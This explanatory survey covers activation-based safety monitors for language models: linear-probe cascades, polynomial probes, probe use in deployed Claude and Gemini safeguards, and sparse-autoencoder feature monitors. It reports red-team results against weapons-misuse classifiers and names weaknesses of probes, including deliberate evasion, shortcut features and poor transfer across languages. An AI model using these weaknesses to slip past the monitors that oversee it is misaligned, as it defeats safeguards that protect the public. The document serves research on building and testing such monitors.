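Suppose that both classifiers give harmless texts normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Target scores have the same spread, with a mean of 2 on the strong classifier and 1.5 on the weak one. At an FPR of 1%, the strong classifier catches 37% of targets and the weak one 20%. The average of the two scores has a mean of 1.75 for targets and a standard deviation of

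σ = √((1 + ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores among texts of the same class. A high ρ means that the same harmless texts look suspicious to both classifiers.

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the average | Targets caught at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 30% |

Averaging the two classifiers' scores catches far more targets than the strong classifier does alone if their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.9, the errors hardly cancel, and the average does worse than the strong classifier because the weak one mostly dilutes its score.

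Filtering can help even without averaging. Suppose the second stage alone would wrongly flag 1,000 harmless texts in a million, and the first stage escalates 10% of harmless texts and 99% of targets. If their errors are independent, about 100 of the 1,000 false alarms remain, while the cascade loses about 1% of the second stage's true alarms. If the same texts mislead both stages, all 1,000 false alarms remain. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think filtering explains why their cascade sometimes did slightly better than its second stage alone.

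Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested whether a probe's errors differ from those of language-model classifiers. They compared how a probe, a small classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and an extra-small classifier about a third of its size ranked the same attempted attacks used in their tests of the probe's training. The probe's ranking agreed less with the small classifier's than the extra-small classifier's did. Lower accuracy can't easily explain this, because the probe let fewer attacks through than the extra-small classifier and almost matched the small one. The probe seems to pick up somewhat different evidence, although the team trained all three on the same kind of data.

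Averaging the probe's scores with the small classifier's let through fewer attacks than using either alone, and fewer than averaging the two language-model classifiers. The team chose the weights for each average on the test data, which favours the combinations, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the small classifier. They also tested a cascade that ran the small classifier only on exchanges the probe flagged as suspicious, then averaged the two scores for those exchanges. It still outperformed the small classifier alone, with a hundredth of the computation.

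### Extra terms for hard cases

A cascade can also stay inside the probe. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extended a linear probe into a polynomial whose later terms the monitor computes only when the earlier ones leave doubt. If z is the text's average activation, the score after n terms is

sₙ = b + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ, with k running from 2 to n and r from 1 to 64

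The first two parts are an ordinary linear probe. The term for k = 2 adds products of pairs of entries, so it can respond when two entries are high together. The term for k = 3 adds products of three entries, and so on up to k = 5.

Oldfield and colleagues train the polynomial one term at a time. They fit the linear probe, freeze it, fit the second-order term to improve the probe's predictions, freeze that, and continue. Each shortened version of the polynomial is then a usable classifier. Training only the complete polynomial left the shortened versions unreliable.

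In use, the monitor converts the score to a value between 0 and 1 after each term and stops if that value falls outside the band from τ to 1 − τ. With τ = 0.2, a linear score of 0.4 becomes 0.60, which is inside the band, so the monitor computes the second-order term. If that term adds 1.5, the new score of 1.9 becomes 0.87, which is outside the band, and the monitor stops. On a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, this procedure often matched the full polynomial while using slightly more parameters per prompt than a linear probe.

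On the test prompts of WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests, the full polynomial's F1 exceeded the linear probe's by only 0.04 to 1.35 points on four models. Both kinds of probe scored 9 to 13 points lower on the test prompts than on the validation prompts, so the change of data affected F1 much more than the extra terms did. Improvements for some categories of harm were larger, up to 10%.

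Stopping early saves little computation. The full polynomial needs 257 dot products per text, compared with one for the linear probe. For activations with 4,096 entries, the full polynomial takes about two million operations per text, while a classifier with eight billion parameters needs about 16 billion for every token. An operator who finds the extra terms useful could compute all of them for every text. The design's main advantage is that it needs no second model. But every term works on the same averaged activation, so if a long prompt has diluted the evidence, the later terms can't recover it. Oldfield and colleagues suggest that a language model could serve as a further stage.

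### A complete system and its tests

The final system from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues puts a linear probe in front of a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer. If the probe's score passes the escalation threshold, the classifier reads the exchange too, and the final score is

z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

The team started with their version of the previous generation, which had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. They replaced these with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. They then built a cascade of two language models, and finally put the probe in front.

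| System | Compute, relative to the previous generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The compute formula explains most of the last saving. In the cascade of language models, the first stage uses about a third as much compute as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. The average compute is therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of one run of the second stage, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43.

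The final system used about one-fortieth of the compute of the original exchange classifier. Part of this reduction came from the updated second-stage classifier, which alone used a third as much compute as the original. The cascade and the probe account for the remaining factor of about 14.

The refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic for a month without acting on the results. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500. More than 99% of the escalated exchanges therefore passed the second check. Refusing every exchange the probe escalated would have blocked about 110 times as many.

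The team compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that an earlier paper reported for the previous generation. Their own version of that generation refused only 0.073%, so the final system's rate is about a third lower. The exchange classifier and the cascade of two language models refused slightly fewer requests than the final system, so adding the probe saved a lot of compute but led to a few more refusals. The team also found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did, which is another reason not to let it refuse requests by itself.

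In the adversarial tests, people spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The testers found one such vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that succeeded on all eight questions.

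This is the lowest rate of the four systems, but one discovery is too few to rank them. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the cascade of two language models, 198,000 independent attempts would produce at most one discovery about 48% of the time. At the previous generation's rate, the chance would be about 12%. The guarded models also differed, and the team changed the questions and the testers' rewards between rounds. The tests are better evidence that the system that uses less compute is about as robust as those that use more than that it is more robust. Deliberate evasion remains a weakness of probes and of the cascades built on them.

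### Probes in deployed models

Anthropic appears to have kept the design for later models. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, the cyber safeguards of Claude Opus 5 use a probe to screen the activations of all traffic and pass flagged conversations to a trained language-model classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 lists real-time classifiers among its protections against chemical and biological misuse. It also says the cyber safeguards match those of Claude Fable 5, except that Opus 5 may look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user.

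*Section 3*, a third-party summary of the cyber security chapter in Claude Mythos Preview's system card, describes probes that monitor three categories of use. The probes supplement Anthropic's restriction of the model to vetted partners, so the operator relies less on them than it would with a public model. The accounts of probes in Opus 5 and Mythos Preview are second-hand and describe the design, so the measurements on Claude Sonnet 4.5 are better evidence of how well the design works.

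The work of Kramár and colleagues informed the cyber-attack probes that Google now runs in Gemini. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest on the forum LessWrong, reports that both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have deployed cascades that start with a probe. Kramár and colleagues confirm that the probes are deployed but present their own cascade as an experiment, so it is less certain that Gemini's probes pass their uncertain cases to a language model.

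## How a monitor is built from sparse-autoencoder features

A linear probe learns one direction from labelled texts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands or millions of directions from unlabelled activations, and the operator then searches these for ones that respond to the target property. If each direction stands for one recognisable concept, a person can tell which concepts the monitor responds to.

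SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, which He, Shu and colleagues (2024) break into four claims in *Llama Scope*. The claims are that an activation is a sum of separate features, that each feature has its own direction and the length along it gives the feature's strength, that only a few features are present at a time, and that there are more features than the activation has entries. If this is right, many features share each entry, which explains why single entries are hard to interpret.

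### Encoder and decoder

An SAE is a small network that learns to copy an activation h by way of a list of feature strengths. The encoder computes the strengths f₁ to f_F, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F + b

Here eᵢ and cᵢ are the encoder's weights and constant for feature i, dᵢ is the feature's direction in the decoder, b is a fixed vector, and F is the number of features in the dictionary. Apart from the cut at zero, each feature is a weighted sum plus a constant, like a linear probe, so the encoder is a set of F probes fitted without labels.

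Training minimises, over billions of tokens,

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_F)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. With a larger λ, fewer features fire and the reconstruction gets worse.

For example, take activations with two entries and a dictionary of four features that point right, left, up and down. The encoder and decoder use the same directions, every encoder constant is −0.5, and b is zero. The activation h = (3, 0.4) gives:

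| Feature | Direction | Weighted sum plus constant | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (1, 0) | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Left | (−1, 0) | −3 − 0.5 = −3.5 | 0 |
| Up | (0, 1) | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0 |
| Down | (0, −1) | −0.4 − 0.5 = −0.9 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2.5 × (1, 0) = (2.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41. The SAE has shrunk the first entry and set the second to zero. Constants of −0.5 are the best choice for this dictionary when λ = 1. When λ = 0.1, the best constants are −0.05, so "right" fires at 2.95 and "up" at 0.35, and the squared error falls to 0.005.

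Newer designs avoid the shrinkage. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest sums, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. The SAEs in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) use JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold, sets sums below it to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. If the encoder constants are zero, TopK with k = 1 and JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 both encode (3, 0.4) as "right" at strength 3, with a squared error of 0.16.

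### Width and sparsity

Zhengfu He and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The wider SAEs have 131,072 features, which is 32 times the number of entries in an activation (4,096). Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active per token. One SAE used in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) has about 131,000 features and an L0 of 114, so fewer than one feature in a thousand fires on a typical token. Features vary widely in how often they fire. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, while others, called dead features, never fire. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could die in training without countermeasures, and that 7% were dead in their largest SAE with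 them.

A wider dictionary or a higher L0 generally gives a better copy of the activations, but a good copy doesn't guarantee useful features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could copy every activation perfectly, using one feature per token, by giving each activation its own feature, without finding any structure. For monitors, L0 seems to matter more than width. Across Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 classification tasks, classifiers built on SAEs with a higher L0 did better, while width made little difference.

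### From features to an alarm

Building the monitor takes four steps:

1. Encode every token. At an L0 of 114, a 200-token text gives about 26 million strengths, of which roughly 23,000 are above zero.
2. Pool each feature over the text, usually by its maximum: zᵢ = maxₜ fᵢ(hₜ).
3. Choose the features that bear on the target property.
4. Set a threshold on one feature, or fit a linear classifier to several.

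A linear probe usually combines the columns into a score for each token and then pools the scores, whereas an SAE monitor pools each column first, so the features it combines can come from different parts of the text. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, preliminary work at Anthropic on detecting bioweapons prompts, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues estimate that taking each feature's maximum over the prompt gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features as reading only the last token.

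The maximum suits SAE features better than columns of raw activations, which have no natural zero or sign. A feature's strength is never negative, so its maximum shows whether the feature fired anywhere and how strongly. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found that taking maxima improved classifiers on SAE features from GPT-4o but made classifiers on its raw activations worse. For judging the sentiment of film reviews, however, the last token worked better, perhaps because the model had already gathered the evidence there. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found only a small advantage for the maximum on harmful requests, and suspect that the model had likewise already gathered the evidence at the last token.

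The standard way to choose features is to rank them by the difference between classes,

Δᵢ = |average of zᵢ over targets − average of zᵢ over harmless texts|

and keep the k largest. This favours features that fire strongly. Suppose two features never fire on harmless texts. One fires at strength 50 on 2% of targets and the other at strength 1.2 on 80% of them. The first has a difference of 1.0 and the second 0.96, so the ranking prefers the feature that misses 98% of targets. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) avoids this in its toxicity detector by looking for features that fire much more often on toxic texts than on clean ones. Smith and colleagues also tried logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero, and refitted the surviving features without the penalty. The results were similar to those from ranking by class means.

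An operator can also choose features by their descriptions. A language model reads passages on which a feature fires and briefly describes what they have in common. Kantamneni and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe the top eight features for each of three tasks and OpenAI's o1 rank them by relevance. For detecting the phrase "living room", o1 ranked a feature for mentions of living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on altered test texts by 0.024 for this task and 0.052 for another. For the third task, recognising politicians among historical figures, all eight features seemed necessary.

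Feature descriptions can expose a shortcut before the monitor goes live. Smith and colleagues found that a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only their harmless set contained questions. But descriptions are often too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation "stop" gets a high score. An operator who relied on that explanation would expect alarms on other uses of "stop", where the feature doesn't fire.

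### Three monitors called SAE probes

The term "SAE probe" covers three different monitors:

| Monitor | Score | What the labels determine |
|---|---|---|
| Single feature | zᵢ | Which feature to use |
| k-feature classifier | v₁z₁ + … + v_k z_k + c | Which k features to use, their weights and the constant |
| All-feature classifier | The same sum over all F features | Up to F weights and the constant |

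In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) built single-feature monitors that detect whether a passage answers a question. They searched about 131,000 features on the last token with five-fold cross-validation, then fitted only a scale and a constant to each of the best ones. This fit leaves a feature's ranking of texts unchanged, or reverses it if the scale is negative.

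A monitor can use the maximum activation of a single JumpReLU SAE feature over all tokens. If its alarm threshold is above the feature's own threshold, it raises exactly the same alarms as a max-pooled linear probe with weights eᵢ, constant cᵢ and the same alarm threshold. The only difference is that these weights come from training the SAE, while a probe's weights are usually learned from labelled examples.

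A monitor with few fitted numbers can still overfit, because the search for features uses the labels. If 131,072 features each classified texts at random, the best would get about 72% of 100 training texts right. With the 2,000 texts that Heindrich and colleagues used for their search, the best would get only about 55% right.

Kantamneni and colleagues built k-feature classifiers with k = 16 when they wanted a readable monitor and k = 128 when they wanted accuracy. Tillman and Mossing found that about 1,000 features worked best overall, though ten were competitive for detecting harassment when training data was plentiful. Bricken and colleagues also tried decision trees, whose thresholds were all close to zero, so each step effectively tests whether a feature fired. One simplified tree used three features, which represented dangerous pathogens, turning something into an aerosol and keeping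 a pathogen viable. The trees were less accurate than logistic regression but much easier to follow.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses all three kinds of monitor, with one, two, five and all features. An all-feature classifier can have 131,073 fitted parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. Bricken and colleagues constrained theirs with an L1 penalty.

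The cut at zero is what makes these classifiers more than linear probes. Without it, a weighted sum of features on one token would be

Σᵢ vᵢ(eᵢ·h + cᵢ) + c = (Σᵢ vᵢeᵢ)·h + (Σᵢ vᵢcᵢ + c)

which is a linear probe with weights Σᵢ vᵢeᵢ. Pooling each feature by its maximum also breaks the equality, since the maxima can fall on different tokens.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

In the small example, suppose that targets have the activation (3, 0.4) and harmless texts have (3, −0.4). A linear probe with w = (0, 1) separates them perfectly. The SAE with constants of −0.5 encodes both with "right" at 2.5 and every other feature at zero, so no classifier on its features can separate them. Before the SAE sets negative sums to zero, the sums for "up" still differ, at −0.1 for targets and −0.9 for harmless texts.

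Tillman and Mossing tried classifiers on these uncut sums, because an SAE that keeps 64 features out of about half a million discards a lot. With maximum pooling, skipping the cut made no substantial difference. On film reviews, a classifier on the last token's uncut sums did about as well as a probe on the raw activation.

Gao and colleagues reported that replacing GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. That result reflects the loss of any information the model uses to predict the next word, and a monitor may need very little of that information. Smith and colleagues therefore measured the loss directly for the detection of harmful requests. They trained one linear probe on the activations of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and another on the SAE reconstructions of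 those activations. The second probe's AUROC was only 0.0018 lower on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on prompts from other datasets with new jailbreaks, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed most of the loss. Further training of the SAE on chat data reduced the 0.048 gap to 0.039.

One remedy is to give the classifier the residual h − ĥ as well as the features. In the example, the residual is (0.5, 0.4), which contains both the missing second entry and the amount by which the penalty shrank "right". Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on the residual and added its output to that of the features, which matched the performance of raw activations where the features alone had done worse. To their surprise, the residual alone did about as well as the features, possibly because shrinkage leaves a trace of every feature in the residual. Adding the residual makes the classifier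 harder to interpret, because nobody has a description of what the residual contains.

The SAE's training data also affects what information the SAE keeps. Bricken and colleagues got better bioweapons classifiers on most of their test sets by oversampling biology texts when training the SAE. They also found that the data for the language model, the SAE and the classifier had to be consistent in whether it marked the speakers with "Human" and "Assistant" tags.

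### Ties at zero

A feature that fires on few texts gives all the others the same score, zero. Suppose that, after pooling, a feature is above zero on 3% of harmless texts and 60% of targets. Flagging every text that scores above zero gives an FPR of 3%. The operator can raise the threshold to get a lower FPR, but any threshold below zero flags every text. Allowing an FPR of 10% therefore catches no more targets than allowing 3%, and the monitor can't catch the other 40% of targets without flagging everything. This makes the feature unsuitable as a loose first filter for a cascade.

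A rule based only on whether the feature fired has a false-positive rate of either 3% or, if it never raises an alarm, zero. It is therefore useless when the limit on false positives is 1%.

The gap is not visible in the AUROC because a tie counts as half a success. Joining the points (0, 0), (0.03, 0.6) and (1, 1) with straight lines gives an area of 0.785. Nearly all of that area lies under the segment from (0.03, 0.6) to (1, 1), and no threshold puts the monitor at a point between those two ends.

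Combining features reduces ties. If each feature fires on 3% of harmless texts, independently of the others, then 61% of those texts activate none of 16 features, and 2% activate none of 128. Uncut sums rarely tie.

Longer texts also have fewer tied scores, but each extra token adds a chance of a false alarm. A feature that fires on one harmless token in 10,000, independently each time, fires at least once in 3% of harmless 300-token texts and 63% of harmless 10,000-token texts. An operator who checks only whether a feature fired therefore can't assume that an FPR measured on short texts will hold for long ones.

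### Cost per token

The encoder of a 131,072-feature SAE multiplies every entry of the activation by a weight for every feature:

131,072 × 4,096 = 536,870,912

The full encoder takes about 537 million multiplications per token, compared with 4,096 for a linear probe. Including additions, it uses about 7% as many operations as a second model with eight billion parameters would.

A monitor that uses only a few features may not need the rest:

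| Features computed | Multiplications per token | Share of full encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 0.0008% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.012% |
| 128 | 524,288 | 0.10% |
| 1,000 | 4,096,000 | 0.76% |
| All 131,072 | 536,870,912 | 100% |

The operator can skip the other features in the original SAE design and in JumpReLU, because each feature there depends only on its own weights, constant and threshold. Under TopK, a feature fires only if its sum is among the k largest, so the encoder has to compute every sum. In the small example with k = 1 and zero constants, "up" has a sum of 2 for both (1, 2) and (3, 2). It fires at 2 on (1, 2) but is zero on (3, 2), because "right" has a larger sum there.

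The usual solution is to train with TopK and then replace it with one fixed threshold, chosen so that k features fire on an average token. He and colleagues did this for the Llama SAEs, and Tillman and Mossing did it for theirs. The replacement changes which features fire on a given token, so the operator has to fit the classifier and its alarm threshold afterwards. Gao and colleagues found that a fixed threshold reconstructed activations as well as TopK when no more features fired on average than in training, but did worse when more fired.

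When a method works out feature strengths jointly, a monitor has to compute all of them even if it uses only a few, because each strength depends on how much of the activation the other features already account for. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a sparse-coding method that solves a separate problem for each activation, and compares it with an SAE that also computes in repeated steps. Both need more computation per token than a single pass through an encoder. A monitor that uses the residual h − ĥ also needs the strengths of all the features, whichever rule the SAE uses.

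## Linear probes and SAE features compared

A linear probe on raw activations takes almost no compute to run, so an operator needs a reason to add an SAE. People who favour SAE features argue that if the superposition hypothesis is right and an SAE recovers the model's concept directions, then an operator with a trained SAE only has to find the few concepts that matter to the monitor.

On this view, a monitor built from SAE features should need few labels. Suppose an operator has five target texts and five harmless ones, and a feature fires at random on 3% of texts. The chance that it fires on all five targets and none of the harmless texts is 0.03⁵ × 0.97⁵, or about one in 48 million. Among 131,072 such features, the expected number of accidental matches is about 0.003, so a feature that fits all ten texts is probably a real match. A dense probe, which is fitted to all the columns of the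 raw activation, can fit almost any ten texts perfectly, so a perfect fit is not evidence that it detects the target.

By the same reasoning, SAE features should generalise better than a dense probe. The probe may mix the target concept with anything else that distinguished the training texts, while a feature for dangerous pathogens should respond to any mention of them, however it is worded. A monitor built on SAE features should also be interpretable, because the features that trigger an alarm come with descriptions.

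All of this depends on the features being close to the model's own concepts. The calculation also assumes that features fire independently of a text's subject. If all five targets are about chemistry, every common chemistry feature will fit them.

### Accuracy on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest test of the accuracy claims. Their 113 tasks include judging whether a headline made the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. The main results use Gemma-2-9B and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

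Every probe in the main test took its input from the last token at layer 20, where the dense probes did best. The dense probes used five methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The team tried ten settings of each. The SAE probes all used logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the classes. The team tested SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million features.

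The team tested whether SAE probes help someone who already has the dense methods. For each task, they trained every probe, kept the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and measured its AUROC on test data. They did this with and without the SAE probes among the candidates. Adding a candidate can lower the test AUROC. Suppose logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.90 on both validation and test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 on validation data and 0.88 on test data. The team would then choose the SAE probe, and the final monitor's test AUROC would be 0.02 lower.

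With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, validation favoured an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. This result alone does little damage to the case for SAEs, since knowing the right concepts in advance should matter least when labels are plentiful. The harder conditions are more informative:

| Condition | What the team varied | Comparison | Effect of SAE features |
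|---|---|---|---|
| Ample data | Nothing | Best probe by validation, with and without SAE probes | Slightly worse |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Same | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% targets | Same | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe with 128 features | No meaningful gain at any noise level |
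| Shifted data | Altered test texts for eight tasks | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | Often worse |

The last two conditions use a direct comparison because the validation data would be unreliable. With label noise, the validation labels are wrong too, and with shifted data, the validation texts don't resemble the test texts.

The best dense method also beat the best SAE probe on average in every condition when the team compared the two directly. This helps answer a possible objection that the procedure is unfair to SAEs, because having several SAE probes gives them several chances to look good on validation data by luck. The team had also chosen the SAE settings partly from test results on the ordinary tasks, which should have favoured SAEs.

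The scarce-data result is the strongest evidence against the argument, which implies that SAE features should help most when data is scarce. SAE probes did win on some individual datasets, and they scored best in validation on up to 40 datasets under the harder conditions. But choosing probes by validation score didn't improve results on average, so an operator can't rely on it to find the tasks where SAE features help. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might give only a mild advantage, so their results don't prove that the SAE features are the wrong ones.

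Better SAEs might change the outcome, but progress on this measure has been slow. The team compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all trained on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### How much of the advantage comes from pooling

An SAE monitor usually takes each feature's maximum over the whole text, so a last-token test may understate what it can do. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison with 128 features. A last-token SAE probe beat last-token dense methods on 2.2% of datasets, and a max-pooled SAE probe beat them on 19.6%.

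They then added an attention probe to the dense methods and used validation results to choose between pooled and last-token versions of both the dense and SAE probes. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The paper reports 60 datasets, but the three win rates match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. If there were 46 datasets, the fall from 19.6% to 8.7% is a difference of five datasets.

This experiment may explain the earlier results at Anthropic. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported that SAE features slightly outperformed raw activations at detecting prompts about biological weapons. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, that comparison used a single dataset, and its dense baseline took the maximum of each column of the raw activations. This rule suits raw activations poorly and worked badly when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it. They couldn't check the original result because they didn't have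 the dataset.

Tillman and Mossing reported the most favourable large comparison, on activations from a version of GPT-4o. They tested four tasks:

- **Harassment and violence.** Experts had labelled 2,610 passages for each category of restricted content.
- **False answers.** The model answered difficult factual questions five times each. The researchers kept only questions that it got right every time or wrong every time, and sampled 10,000 answers to train and test on.
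- **Sentiment.** About 10,000 film reviews were either positive or negative.

On the first three tasks, max-pooled SAE probes did better than a dense probe on the last token. On sentiment, they did worse when training data was scarce. Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes when running extra tokens through the model is impractical.

If the operator can process extra tokens, the paper recommends prompted probing, its version of the suffix probe, with a question such as whether the passage contains violence. This method needed the fewest labels and did about as well as SAE probes when labels were plentiful. With enough training data, all the probes could beat asking the model directly, especially at recognising the model's own false answers.

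Combining the question with SAE features brought little further gain. Tillman and Mossing suggest that both methods gather evidence from the whole text. The question makes the model do this at the last token, while taking each feature's maximum does it afterwards. If so, much of the SAE advantage in their study comes from pooling, which a dense probe can also use.

They did try pooling on the dense side, but an average of activations rescaled to equal length did worse than the last token, as column maxima did. They didn't test an attention probe, the rule that cut the SAE win rate in the other study. Their recommendation therefore holds against a last-token probe, while its advantage over a well-pooled one remains unproven. The two sides also differed in other ways:

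| Comparison | SAE pooling | Dense pooling | Other differences | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Maximum of each feature | Maximum of each column | SAE could train on extra biology texts | SAE slightly ahead |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, main test | Last token | Last token | Five dense methods, one SAE method | Dense ahead |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, pooled test | Last token or maximum | Last token or attention | Validation chose the rule on both sides | SAE won on 8.7% of datasets |
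| Tillman and Mossing | Maximum of each feature | Last token | SAE trained on 144 billion unlabelled tokens | SAE ahead on three of four tasks |

A 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues, which Kantamneni and colleagues discuss, fits the same pattern. Gallifant and colleagues found that SAE features did better than dense probes on safety datasets, but they pooled the SAE features over all tokens and recorded only whether each one fired, while each dense probe read a single token. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried recording only whether each feature fired and found no significant benefit.

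### New languages and new kinds of text

A feature that stands for a concept should keep working when the wording changes. Kantamneni and colleagues traced one failure to a single feature. The task was to detect the phrase "living room" in French texts after training on English ones. The best feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French.

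When the phrase was translated into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. The feature represents the English phrase, so its description was too broad. Removing less relevant features had recovered only a little of the probe's loss on the French texts, so those features were only a small part of the problem.

Tillman and Mossing also found that SAE probes could do worse than dense probes on texts unlike their training data, most clearly when trained on English and tested on other languages. They tested this change and a change between single messages and conversations, each on two categories of content, for four comparisons in all. In two of the four, SAE probes did worse on the unfamiliar texts than last-token dense probes that had done equally well on familiar ones. The prompted probe matched or beat the last-token probe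 in all four.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tests a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the information given. Heindrich and colleagues chose SAE features and trained dense probes on the same 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages and questions about them. At layer 31, the best single features classified about 80% of new SQuAD examples correctly, and the dense probes about 90%. The dense probes had the advantage of fitting a weight to every activation dimension, while each SAE monitor used only one feature.

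Neither the dense probe nor the SAE features transferred reliably to other datasets. Both did well on equations in which a variable might have no value. On questions about the age of either a celebrity or an unknown person, a few features did well and the dense probe did badly. The features did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets the combinations did no better than the best single feature.

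At layer 20, some features worked well on the yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrity questions, but the search on SQuAD hadn't picked them. Heindrich and colleagues see some promise in this, because good features exist even where dense probes fail. However, an operator needs labelled examples from the new domain to find those features, and could use the same examples to retrain the dense probe.

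Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closest to isolating the effect of the SAE itself, in an experiment where SAE reconstruction hurt a linear probe mainly on unfamiliar prompts. Tillman and Mossing summarise the wider Google DeepMind results similarly, saying that SAE methods rarely beat the best alternative and generalised worse.

There is therefore little evidence that SAE features generalise better than dense probes as a rule. Some features transfer where a dense probe fails, but the usual ways of choosing features don't reliably find them.

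### Whether the features are the model's own concepts

If an SAE has found the model's own concepts, it should find them again when retrained with a different random seed. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on ten language models. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature in a second SAE. In five of the models, 47% to 63% of all features were shared, but only 5% to 11% were shared among the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions.

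The cause is a small number of extremely large values that many language models produce on certain tokens. In the middle layers, a single direction can account for 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the activations, and an SAE can rebuild that direction in many ways. For example, it can rebuild the activation (10, 0) from one feature in the direction (1, 0) at strength 10, or from two features in the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at strength 6.25, because their second entries cancel. The TopK rule allows both solutions because it limits how many features fire, not how strongly. Different training runs may therefore produce different solutions.

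A penalty on strength favours the first solution, because its strengths add up to 10 instead of 12.5. Delisle and Tan compared designs for eight models. In all eight, SAEs trained with the original penalty on total activity accordingly shared 95% to 100% of their top 50 features.

The dominant direction also makes SAEs look more accurate than they are. If it accounts for a share w₁ of the variance, and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

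unexplained share outside the direction ≈ unexplained share overall/(1 − w₁)

One set of SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. A monitor usually needs information from outside that direction.

To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtracted the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred across runs. But when they fitted classifiers to 20 features on four tasks covering sentiment, news topics and emotions, the fix changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model.

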